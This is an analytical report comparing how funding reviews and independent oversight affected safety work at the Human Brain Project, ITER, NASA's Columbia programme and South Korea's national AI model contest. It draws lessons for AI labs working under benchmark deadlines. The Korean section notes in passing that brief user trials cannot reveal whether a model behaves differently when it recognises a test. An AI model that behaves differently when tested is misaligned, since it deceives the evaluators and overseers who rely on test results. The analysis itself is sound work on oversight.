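The Human Brain Project supports two views of giving ethicists their own team and budget. One is that the separate budget protects their research from the pressure to deliver technical results. The other is that it isolates their research, because scientists can leave ethics to the ethicists and carry on as before.

The budget figures support the first view. The ethics team lasted through a change of leadership, a new scientific plan and several new grants, although the final evaluation gave it little credit. In a collection of essays, the Human Brain Project (2023) described ethics as part of its core research, with an adequate budget, and contrasted this with other large brain projects that treat ethics only as regulation. People involved in the programme were judging their own work, but the programme did fund ethics.

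However, the protection never faced a hard test, because the team consisted largely of philosophers, social scientists and lawyers. Unlike alignment researchers at an AI lab, they could not easily have switched to the technical work before a review. The brain project therefore shows that a funder can keep a small share in place for a decade, but not that the share would hold if a director badly needed those people elsewhere.

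The team's own account suggests that it was isolated. Stahl and colleagues report that some scientists seemed to regard time spent on ethics as a distraction, and some questioned whether the team had any mandate to make recommendations. The team also found it hard to track its recommendations once they reached other groups. Its members repeatedly had to correct the belief that the project had outsourced ethics to them.

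Timing limited their influence too. Several of the laboratories that built the brain simulations and brain-like computers had begun in 2005, eight years before the flagship started. The ethics team arrived too late to shape these designs but could discuss their consequences. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, conclude that foresight researchers need to start earlier and have an accepted role with a project's governing bodies to affect its priorities. The authors had worked in the part of the team that studied future uses.

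The team did influence some decisions. When it published recommendations on military and other harmful uses of brain research, the project's governing bodies set up a working group to act on them. The team's clearest technical effect was unintended. Aicardi and colleagues recount bringing rival groups of brain modellers together to discuss collaborating. Those talks led to the arrival of The Virtual Brain, the simulation software behind the epilepsy models that Pipa and colleagues later praised.

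The two views therefore concern different questions. A protected budget kept the researchers employed, but their influence depended on whether people with authority over the technical work chose to listen to them. A funder that checks only how much a lab spends on safety could confirm that the full amount was spent without learning that the lab had ignored the results.

In its final phase, from 2020, the project tried to protect its ethics work while giving it more influence. Slides in FLAG-ERA's *RRI in SGA3* (2021) show that it kept a central ethics group but placed other ethics researchers in the technical divisions for brain modelling, consciousness and AI. The central group's leader also sat on the board that oversaw science and infrastructure. Stahl and colleagues hoped that this would make ethics harder to ignore, but they wrote too early to know whether it worked. In an AI lab, the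 same arrangement would bring safety researchers closer to technical decisions, but also to managers who might want their help with the benchmark in month 14.

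## ITER: funding milestones beside an independent nuclear regulator

The Human Brain Project's ethicists could recommend changes but not require them. Safety reviewers have much more power at the ITER fusion reactor. Different reviewers assess its progress and its safety, and the French nuclear regulator can forbid the next step of construction even if the project's funders want it.

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Its goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. Nuclear Engineering International puts the European Union's share of construction costs at 45.6%, and those of the other six members (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) at 9.1% each. The members contribute mostly parts and buildings, and little money.

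### How the members judge progress

The members govern the project through the ITER Council, which compares progress with a baseline. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) defines a baseline as a reference plan that fixes a project's scope, schedule and cost. The council also follows two indices. The schedule index is 1.05 if the project has completed €105 million worth of work by a date when the plan called for €100 million worth. A similar index compares the work done with the money spent. ITER (2025) announced that both had stayed above 1.0 in 2024 and 2025. Neither index measures safety, and a faulty part could count as completed work until someone found the fault.

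ITER's founding agreement also requires an assessment of the project's management every two years. In 2013, assessors led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that their 11 recommendations included replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. Meanwhile, members of the US Congress were pressing for the United States to leave the project. In February 2014, ITER's council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, as ITER (2014) announced.

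Bernard Bigot became director-general in March 2015, but the project's funders were still unhappy a year later. In April 2016 the European Parliament's budget committee voted unanimously against signing off on ITER's budget line, citing cost overruns, delays and mismanagement, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016). Later that month the council accepted an independent review of a new schedule and noted signs that the project was now keeping to its plans.

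Congress had meanwhile asked for a recommendation on whether the United States should stay in ITER. In May 2016 the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, advised staying until 2018 and then reconsidering. This was the closest ITER came to a funding gate, but it covered only one member's share. If the United States had left, the other members would have had to replace the missing parts, but they could still have carried on.

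### First plasma as the headline milestone

In November 2016 the council approved a schedule with "first plasma" in December 2025 and the first use of deuterium and tritium, the reactor's intended fuel, in 2035. These dates come from Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). Nuclear Engineering International gives 2018 as the original target for first plasma.

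ITER's managers designed the 2016 plan to reach first plasma as fast as possible. The machine would have made a brief hydrogen plasma with a current of 100,000 amperes, 1/150 of its full current. It would have run without several important parts, including the divertor, which absorbs intense heat, and the blocks that shield the vessel wall, and workers would then have spent years installing them. ITER now says that the test would have had "relatively minimal scientific value". Like Harpy's success with a restricted grammar, the test would have met an agreed target without showing much about the harder task.

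The funders' wish for a visible result may have made this milestone attractive. ITER explains the design on practical grounds, saying the missing parts could not have been ready before 2025. It also says it had made clear since October 2020 that the 2025 date was unachievable, but the 2016 plan remained the official reference until mid-2024.

### The 2024 baseline

The new plan delays the start of operations so that ITER can begin with a more complete machine:

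| Event | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma | 2025 | no separate milestone |
| Start of research operation | none set | 2034 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in 2022 after Bigot's death, called the previously planned first plasma "symbolic". He put the additional cost to the central organisation at €5 billion in ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*. In November 2024 the council endorsed the overall approach but asked for more work on risks and costs, according to ITER (2024).

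The total cost is much harder to establish. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). News reports still put the whole project at €22 billion, which is less than Europe's contribution and so can't be a full total on the same basis. ITER explains that most members don't have to publish what they spend on the parts they supply.

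The members continued the project after each of these reviews. They changed its managers, accepted later dates and faced higher costs. Because delays are now measured against the new baseline, ITER can be ahead of schedule even though its research will start years after the original date for first plasma.

### Why the regulator refused in 2022

In February 2021, ITER applied to the nuclear regulator, then called ASN, to pass the hold point on welding its vacuum vessel together. The vessel is the steel chamber that will surround the plasma and the first barrier against a release of radioactive material. ASN had a year to decide.

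A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) sent Bigot a letter explaining why it would not lift the hold. Several of its objections depended on one another. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons than the plant was designed for. Neutrons gradually make the surrounding materials radioactive, and ITER's radiation maps did not account for this properly, so ITER could not show that workers would be safe. ITER also had not finished designing the shielding, which is heavy, so nobody could yet calculate the final load on the concrete slab beneath the reactor.

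ASN had let ITER pour that part of the slab in 2014, provided that ITER later showed that the equipment would not overload the slab. In 2022 ITER's model of the building still left out recent design changes and some extreme loads, including a very severe earthquake. It also left out existing damage, such as gaps between the slab and some of the bearings that protect it from earthquakes. ASN also raised a concern about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

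The last objection concerned the vessel. The first two sectors to arrive had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods for welding them and inspecting the welds might not work. ASN urged ITER to avoid any work on these sectors that would be hard to reverse, so that ITER could still repair them. ASN also recommended a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER applied again.

### The module that came back out

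ITER's head of safety and quality, Gilles Perrier, replied publicly in February 2022 that the defects were "limited" and that the refusal had not affected the assembly schedule. Perrier said the first module, which combined a vessel sector with its thermal shield and two magnets, would still go into the reactor pit within weeks because the hold applied only to welding.

ASN had written more broadly that assembly of the tokamak could not begin. ITER's managers described the lowering beforehand as a "major milestone", and the crew carried it out in May 2022. ASN later recorded it in its annual report without calling it a breach.

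ITER's engineers then concluded that the defects made welding in the pit too difficult, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). They had known about the defects before they lowered the module, and they considered repairing it in place. They dropped that idea because corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quotes the project's conclusion that it had "no other solution but to remove" the module.

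Workers lifted the module out in 2023 and took it apart. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some edges of the vessel sectors were up to two centimetres out of place. Technicians added metal to the edges and machined them back into shape, and ITER had to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe.

Assembly later resumed, and the crew installed the seventh of nine modules on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The project is about six months ahead of its new schedule and expects to install the last two modules in the first half of 2027.

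The crew is again installing modules before ITER has the regulator's permission to weld them together. The regulator, now called ASNR, said in its report on 2025 that ITER planned to apply in 2026. The repairs should make installing them early much less risky than it was in 2022. But if ASNR refused and required more work on the sectors, the crew would have to lift modules out with only a few centimetres of clearance, which would be expensive.

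### Did schedule pressure play a part?

The vessel sectors changed shape while manufacturers were welding their segments together, and chlorine left on the cooling pipes during manufacture led to corrosion. Neither of these causes shows that anyone was rushing. ITER also attributes the defects to the novelty of the parts and to the pandemic, which made quality inspections harder.

The evidence is stronger that the schedule affected what ITER did once it knew about the defects. In *ITER*, a whistleblower report revised in March 2022, Michel Claessens (2021) alleged that managers had planned to put the faulty sectors in the pit "so as not to miss the milestone". He warned that repairs there would be very difficult or impossible. The crew lowered the first module in May 2022, and ITER had to remove it in 2023.

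Claessens had lost his job as ITER's head of communications when Bigot arrived, and his account relied largely on anonymous colleagues. He was right about the repair problem, but that does not prove his claim about motive. ITER's managers had also admitted by then that they could not achieve first plasma in 2025, so lowering the module could not have saved the main target. It could still have met an intermediate target or kept an expensive crew working.

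The report contains more serious allegations. Claessens wrote that ITER had cancelled fire protection in most rooms of the nuclear buildings to save time, without telling ASN. A former employee claimed that managers had dismissed three people who refused to install untested components that might endanger maintenance workers. Others described a climate of fear. If true, the fire protection claim would be a direct case of a project cutting safety to meet a schedule. ASN did not mention the claim in its summaries of ITER for 2023, 2024 or 2025, but this omission neither confirms nor refutes it.

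ITER's public replies addressed the defects and delays but not these individual claims. In January 2023 Barabaschi said "There is no scandal here", according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023), and ITER described its difficulties as common to any project with first-of-a-kind parts. In Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain but their duration isn't clear*, Alain Bécoulet, ITER's head of engineering, had called the dispute over the hold point "a learning process" for both sides.

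In late 2023, Barabaschi told a European Parliament committee that ITER had lost the trust of the French nuclear authorities. According to Fusion for Energy's *Addressing ITER's great challenges*, he also said that an overoptimistic schedule and unachievable objectives had left staff unmotivated. When ITER presented its new baseline in 2024, it acknowledged quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture".

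The best independent evidence comes from the regulator. After its 2022 inspections, ASN reported "a lack of safety culture in the handling of certain manufacturing deviations", citing the vessel sectors as an example. It did not blame the schedule. A year later, ASN saw improvements but wanted better handling of defects and better records. ASNR was still asking for both in its report on 2025.

Schedule pressure therefore probably contributed to the decision to install a module with known defects, but there is little evidence that it caused the defects. It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from the funders. A memo linking the decision to a council review would settle the question, but neither Claessens nor ITER has published one.

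### What the regulator could stop

The hold point kept ITER from welding defective sectors together while nobody could show that the slab would carry the finished machine. The delay may have saved the project from a much worse repair. Bécoulet expected ASN to lift the hold by early autumn 2022 and assembly to resume that November. The cracked pipes became public in late November. If ITER had started welding by then, it might have had to cut the sectors apart to reach the pipes.

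The regulator's contribution is hard to measure, though, because ITER's engineers might have stopped anyway. They found independently that welding in the pit would be too difficult, and the second module was still months from completion when ASN refused.

ASN did not stop the crew from lowering the first module. It had asked ITER to avoid steps that would be hard to reverse, but ITER considered this one reversible. ITER was later able to lift the module out, but this required a long halt to assembly. So a hold point works best when the regulator and the project agree on exactly which step is irreversible.

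The regulator's power also could not prevent defects at the factories or make managers welcome bad news. ASN relied on ITER for much of its information, and its report on 2022 stressed that ITER had to supply it promptly and in full. If staff were as afraid to speak as Claessens alleges, some problems might never have reached the regulator.

The regulator also had no control over the official schedule, so ITER could have kept working towards a date its managers knew to be impossible. Once the refusal and the repairs had made the old plan unworkable, the members had to agree to a new one. Slides by Bécoulet list problems with the regulator among the reasons for the new baseline, along with late deliveries, poor quality, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". The funders paid for the delay and kept the safety requirement.

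### Permission in stages

ITER originally had to make a safety case for the project's whole life, but it now also proposes to change this and make one for each phase, using what it learns in that phase to prepare the case for the next. The first phase would involve no fusion. Experiments at low power would follow, and ASN reported plans for a new hold point between those experiments and full power.

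The reason for the proposal is that some of the data needed to show that full power is safe will exist only after the machine has run at lower power. In its report on 2024, ASN said that the approach seemed appropriate for an exploratory project, but warned that ITER might finish one phase and then be unable to demonstrate the safety of the next. The members could therefore spend money until 2039 on a reactor that never gets permission to use its intended fuel.

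By then the regulator would be under enormous pressure to approve. It is better placed than a funder to resist, because a funder that refused would be writing off its own investment.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

ITER had to show that the plant would meet the safety requirements, so ASN could refuse permission without proving that it was dangerous. Without agreed tests for alignment, an AI lab could dispute a refusal indefinitely, or satisfy the reviewer with a test that proved little.

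Fusion doesn't have all the standards it needs either. In April 2026 ASNR exempted ITER's vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment because magnetic forces, not coolant pressure, determine its design. ASNR still supervises the vessel. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, Barabaschi expects the decision to help establish suitable standards for tokamaks, including the largest acceptable weld defect. In June 2026 the ITER Council welcomed the savings in time and money.

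When a regulator removes an unsuitable rule for good technical reasons, the decision can also please the funders, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether the regulator gave in to pressure. At ITER, other engineers can check the reasoning by comparing the magnetic forces with the coolant pressure. Alignment researchers have no comparable calculation to show whether an AI lab could safely drop a test.

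Work is also easier to stop at ITER, because welding two sectors together is a distinct physical act and inspectors can see whether it has happened. A regulator might similarly forbid an AI lab to train its next model, but it would be much less likely to notice if the lab moved ten safety researchers to benchmark work four months before a funding review.

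## The shuttle Columbia: a programme on probation with a fixed date

No outside regulator could stop a shuttle launch the way the French nuclear regulator could stop welding at ITER. NASA set its own safety requirements, and the managers who had to keep the shuttle on schedule could also approve exceptions to them. From November 2001, these managers worked under an explicit funding gate. Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003.

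The accident led to an unusually thorough search of a public agency's records. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis*, 13 board members and about 120 investigators worked for nearly seven months. They obtained internal emails, interviews with staff, and the charts that managers showed NASA's head each month, which let them trace a deadline from the White House down to individual engineering decisions.

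### A gate for the space station

When George W. Bush became president in January 2001, the International Space Station was $4 billion over its projected budget. The new administration limited the station to a smaller design for three astronauts, known as "core complete", as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts. The last American piece would be Node 2, a connecting module for the European and Japanese laboratories. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress in May 2001 that NASA's credibility would "hang in the balance".

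That November Thomas Young, who chaired a task force on the station's costs, proposed what became known as a "performance gate". NASA would have two years to show that it could manage the smaller station. If an assessment in autumn 2003 went well, NASA could plan a larger one. If not, construction would end at core complete. O'Keefe accepted the idea for the administration and said it placed the burden of proof on NASA. A week later Bush nominated him to run the agency, where he would be responsible for meeting the test.

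The assessment would take place before Node 2 flew, so the launch was not formally the test. The task force had also recommended limiting the shuttle to four flights a year to save money, and planners calculated that at this rate Node 2 could fly by 19 February 2004. That date nevertheless became the focus of NASA's plan to regain credibility. According to the Board, the agency risked losing political support for a larger station if it missed the date, and its new leaders saw an on-time launch as an endorsement of their approach. Young's task force warned in December 2002 of "significant risk" in the schedule.

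### How the schedule lost its slack

NASA's planners thought the date realistic in 2001, and managers assumed they could postpone it if they had a good reason. But the shuttles had to deliver the station's parts in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight now delayed the flights after it. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded all four shuttles, and Discovery would be in maintenance for another 17 months. To catch up, managers decided to refit Columbia for a station flight in October 2003.

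Reaching the target required ten launches in less than 16 months. The last four, a full year's quota under the original plan, would take place within five months. The Board compared this workload with the one just before the Challenger accident, which killed seven astronauts in 1986.

The managers of the shuttle and station programmes briefed O'Keefe every month, and more than half their slides typically covered the days of margin left before Node 2. Charts from December 2002 show each setback and what managers had done to regain time. They had authorised work over the winter holidays, reduced structural inspection requirements for the shuttle, and cut back testing of station parts at Kennedy Space Center. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004.

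Training also suffered. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission, and NASA had assigned five of them to the next one. The Board concluded that the schedule had made managers either willing to delay recertification or too busy to notice the missed deadlines.

By December managers thought Node 2 would most likely fly between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but they kept the official target at 19 February.

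### Why foam stopped holding up launches

NASA's design requirements did not allow the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris, but pieces of its insulating foam came off on most flights. Some of the largest came from a ramp on the left side of the strut that joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA normally classed such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant a specific part of the agency had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

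| Foam loss from the left ramp | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Anomaly, closed after repairs to the shuttle |
| January 1990 | Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
| June 1992 | Anomaly, closed as an "accepted flight risk" |
| October 1992 and 1994 | Nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | No anomaly, only a request to find the cause |
| January 2003 | Columbia's last flight |

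In October 2002 a piece of foam about 30 centimetres long hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the foam loss as an anomaly. A committee chaired by the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, instead asked the tank's engineers to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. Managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

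At the review before the November launch, the manager of the tank project wrongly argued that the ramp's design had not changed since much earlier flights. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 1% chance of losing foam from the same area. The Board later put the rate at about 10%, counting Columbia's foam loss and the two that NASA had missed. Over the nine flights through Node 2, the chance of at least one more foam loss would be 9% at a rate of 1% per flight and 61% at a rate of 10%.

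Delaying the November flight beyond early December would have made NASA miss the Node 2 date and kept the station's crew in orbit past an agreed limit of 180 days. Managers therefore had a reason to launch on time besides the gate.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam from the left ramp struck its wing 82 seconds later. Staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but senior managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reread the argument for the November launch and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam were about how it would affect the next launch.

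### What the Board blamed

In its formal finding on the schedule, the Board wrote cautiously that the countdown to Node 2 "may have begun to influence managers' decisions", including the one about the foam loss in October. Its introduction to the same chapter was less cautious, stating that the goal had "encouraged" managers to keep flying. News coverage tended towards the stronger version. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), for example, lists schedule pressure among the factors that contributed to the accident.

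The Board was more certain that the pressure existed. Senior managers denied that it was excessive, but staff in both programmes said there was a great deal of it and worried about safety. The Board judged that the weight of evidence supported the staff.

It also concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Each safe landing since 1981 had made foam look less dangerous. People who were praised for finding spare days in the schedule also had trouble admitting that a date was impossible.

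Tight budgets had added to the strain for a decade. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. From 1994 the White House required NASA to cover the space station's cost overruns from its human spaceflight budget, in which the shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA cut its five-year plan for shuttle upgrades from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion between one annual budget request and the next. This cut was the clearest loss of safety funding in the Board's account, but the Board attributed it mainly to rising operating costs within a fixed budget, not to the performance gate.

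Independent safety oversight was also weak. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created the office without that authority, and each spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff under its own director. Admiral Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

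### What NASA's managers replied

O'Keefe told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2003 that NASA now accepted the finding on schedule pressure as fact, but he described the problem as a failure of communication. He said managers had understood the launch dates as steps towards the best order for assembling the station and had "failed to get that message out clearly".

Gehman also described a breakdown in communication. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes him as saying that managers "to a person" denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. The managers thought they could postpone the launch, but the people preparing it did not believe that. As with ARPA-E, leniency relieves pressure only if people expect it.

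Miscommunication can't be the whole explanation, though. The managers themselves reduced tests and inspections to regain time, and kept the February target even though they expected to miss it.

### How much the case shows about gates

NASA's charts come closer than any evidence from DARPA, ARPA-E, the EU flagships or ITER to a memo showing that a gate displaced safety work. They record that NASA cut inspections and tests to regain days before the Node 2 launch. NASA kept that launch date because it needed to satisfy the people who would decide the station's future.

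The charts don't show that those particular cuts contributed to the accident. The decision about the October foam loss matters more, but its link to the gate is weaker. In its chapter on the decision, the Board quoted no memo giving the Node 2 date as the reason. It inferred the date's influence from the timing and the other pressures on managers.

NASA had also been relaxing its treatment of foam for years before it faced the gate. In 1992 it launched a shuttle before resolving the foam anomaly from the previous flight. The October 2002 decision went further than earlier ones, as the gate explanation would predict, but it is also consistent with this long trend and with the need to bring the station's crew home.

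Investigators searched these records because seven people had died. They would not have searched the records of a programme that met a similar deadline without an accident, even if its managers had cut the same tests. Columbia therefore shows how a gate can affect safety decisions, but not how often this happens or how often those decisions end in disaster.

The shuttle programme was also flying missions, not doing research. Its managers cut back inspections, tests and training, which NASA knew how to do and could schedule. Alignment research is less predictable, so a lab director could delay it with less immediate evidence that anything was missing.

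NASA's managers had strong reasons to avoid an accident, since losing a shuttle would end any chance of meeting the date. They seem to have misjudged the danger rather than knowingly risked lives to save time. That differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker deliberately moves effort to the rewarded task. Schedule pressure at NASA may instead have lowered the standard of proof for calling the foam safe. An AI lab facing a benchmark deadline could misjudge an ambiguous safety test in the same way, even if it moved no one off safety work.

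### The independent technical authority

The Board recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly check whether deadlines were adding unacceptable risk. It also wanted to take some decisions away from the managers who had to meet those deadlines. *Organizational Structure*, part of a later NASA review, quotes the Board's call for an independent technical authority with "complete control" over the shuttle's specifications and requirements and any waivers to them. Managers who wanted to fly despite the foam would then have needed permission from engineers who were not responsible for the launch date.

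NASA had already announced a new engineering and safety centre. Gehman told the U.S. House of Representatives that this was a good start but did not fully meet the recommendation. The authority also needed its own money and engineers who understood why NASA had written each requirement. SpaceNews reported that O'Keefe called the recommendation one of the Board's most difficult and chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to guide the work.

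The resulting system gave authority to individual engineers known as technical warrant holders. A central fund paid for their work, and they did not report to programme managers. Their authority equalled a programme manager's on questions of human safety, and NASA headquarters settled disputes. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes private grumbling about how long they took to evaluate risks before the first flight after the accident. Wayne Hale, who by then chaired the mission management team, praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation".

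NASA did let the date of that flight slip. The first target was December 2003, as Representative Jerry Costello noted at the U.S. House hearing. By September 2003 the proposed date was 11 March 2004, according to AIP's *Hearings Review Columbia Accident Investigation Report, NASA Response* (2003), and Discovery did not go to the launch pad until April 2005. This time NASA had both a date and a list of safety conditions that worked much like a threshold criterion. Warwick reports that the Board wanted 15 of its 29 recommendations carried out before the shuttle flew again.

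The warrant system lasted only about a year in its original form. After the first return flight, O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, and NASA's chief engineer began moving its authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. In early 2006 Griffin told senior staff that programme managers still could not change the technical requirements for safe operation. Before each flight, the engineers had to certify that the requirements were adequate, the programme manager had to certify that the programme had met them, and the safety office had to certify that the manager had complied.

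NASA therefore kept the principle of separate authority, but engineers who worked on a project could now hold authority over its safety requirements. If engineers and a programme manager could not agree, NASA's administrator made the final decision, and the administrator also had to answer to the White House and Congress for costs and launch dates. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote most of the Board's chapter on the parallels with Challenger, warned in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that economic strain and schedule pressure persisted at NASA.

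## South Korea's national AI model contest

South Korea's government has eliminated teams from its contest to build a national AI model, whereas DARPA threatened to eliminate teams in its GALE translation programme but kept all three after the first test. Six teams have competed for the Korean government's support, and in 2026 it removed three of them, including one whose score was high enough to continue. This contest resembles the invented lab with a benchmark deadline more closely than the earlier cases do, because the teams build large general-purpose AI models and face a review roughly every six months.

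### How the contest works

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the contest, formally called the Independent AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The ministry wants Korean ones because it worries about depending on foreign models for technology, culture and economic security. According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the government gives each team computer chips, helps pay for its data and lets it call itself a "K-AI company". Reviews every six months were to reduce the number of teams until 2027.

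Work began in August 2025 with five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI's consortium included ETRI, which describes itself as the only government-funded research institute in the contest. The ministry planned to cut the field to two by the end of 2026. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the ministry's original goal was a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones.

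Most of the teams are companies with other income, so failing a review removes them from the contest but doesn't necessarily close the lab. LG and SK Telecom could probably afford to continue alone. A start-up would find it much harder to replace the chips the ministry supplies. By August 2026 the ministry was providing 768 Nvidia B200 processors, and it raised that to about 1,000 for the next stage.

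### Naver passes the tests and goes out

The first review, in January 2026, gave each team a score out of 100. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts 35, and a panel of 49 experienced AI users, including heads of start-ups, 25. The benchmark points had three parts:

- 20 points for 13 international tests that every team took
- 10 points for five tests that compared each team's model with a leading foreign model it had chosen as its target
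- 10 points for a test set from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body

LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI scored too low to continue. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, but it also removed Naver Cloud, which was among the top four, because the company's model did not meet the contest's independence requirement.

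The ministry's notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean team had designed and trained itself, rather than adapted from a foreign model. According to Digital Today, the ministry let teams use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and retrain the model from scratch. Teams also had to disclose what they had borrowed and be free to run and develop the model without a foreign owner's permission.

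Naver's model used open-source encoders, the components that convert video and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. The licences allowed this, but Naver had kept the encoders' trained weights. The company argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed parts played a minor role. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had started. Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete for the place the ministry then opened to a new team.

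### What made the independence rule enforceable

Teams had to meet the independence requirement however well their models performed. The requirement also worked against capability to some extent, since a team that reuses a good encoder saves the work of training one. The ministry still enforced it against one of the country's best-known technology companies, even though it then had to recruit a replacement. A public funder can therefore remove a high-performing AI team for failing a requirement unrelated to performance.

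A safety requirement would be harder to enforce in the same way. The experts could look in technical reports and training logs to see whether a team had reset its weights, and Naver's own report mentioned the encoders. But no log can show whether a model will behave as intended in new conditions. A funder could more easily check whether a team had carried out specified safety tests and given reviewers the full results.

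Even the independence rule left room for dispute. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said the contest's guidelines had included examples and that Naver had not asked about its encoders beforehand. But he also promised to give more detailed guidance before the second review on what "from scratch" meant. A team that learned the rule's exact meaning only after failing it had little chance to change its plans.

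The ministry also had a strong reason to be strict, because the project's purpose was independence. A national model that relied on borrowed parts would have weakened the case for funding it. Safety is not as central to the contest, so Naver's removal shows that a funder can remove a team, but not that the ministry would remove one over safety.

The penalty was also limited. By August, Naver Cloud was bidding with LG for a separate state project to build a cybersecurity model, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). A lab has much less at stake when missing a threshold means losing one grant rather than closing, and officials may be more willing to enforce the threshold as a result.

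### The best benchmark score comes last

Motif Technologies, a small company, took the open place in February. Six months later its model, Motif 3, scored higher than the other three teams' models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), but the ministry still removed Motif from the contest. An outside firm compiles the index from tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and the ability to carry out tasks.

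For this second review the ministry kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what went into it. The AAII now counted for 25 of the benchmark points and the NIA tests for the other 15. Members of the public joined the user panel, with 10 of its 25 points. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the results, which the ministry published after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed:

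| Team | AAII (25) | NIA tests (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG. It outscored LG by 4.1 points on the AAII but trailed by 4.8 in the users' scores and 2.4 in the experts'. Ryu attributed the result mainly to Motif's lower usability score. The ministry had deliberately given usability more weight by raising the experts' category for a model's wider use and contribution from 10 points to 15.

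Motif objected that the users knew which company had made each model and might have favoured famous names. Nobody has established how much this mattered. The ministry had kept the names visible because it thought users could identify a model from its answers anyway.

The AAII score counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so a lab that focused on it alone would have neglected most of the review. But most of the other points rewarded things that a company already wants, such as popular services, partners and plans for growth. Users rated how accurate and helpful they found a model, and a few sessions on a website would tell them little about whether it behaved differently when it recognised a test. Some users might even have found a model less useful if it refused dangerous requests more often.

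### What safety was worth

Safety earned points in both reviews. In January the NIA tests covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. If the five areas counted equally, safety was worth 2 points out of 100. By August the tests covered eight areas, including "safety" and "social safety". If those eight counted equally, the two safety areas were worth 3.75 points together.

The ministry has given no separate figure for safety. The areas can't have been weighted quite equally, because Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom on the NIA tests (732.4 against 728.7) but received slightly fewer points. As a rough estimate, though, if the weights were equal and nothing else in their scores had changed, SK Telecom and Upstage could have scored zero in both safety areas and still finished ahead of Motif, while LG might have lost its place with the same zeros.

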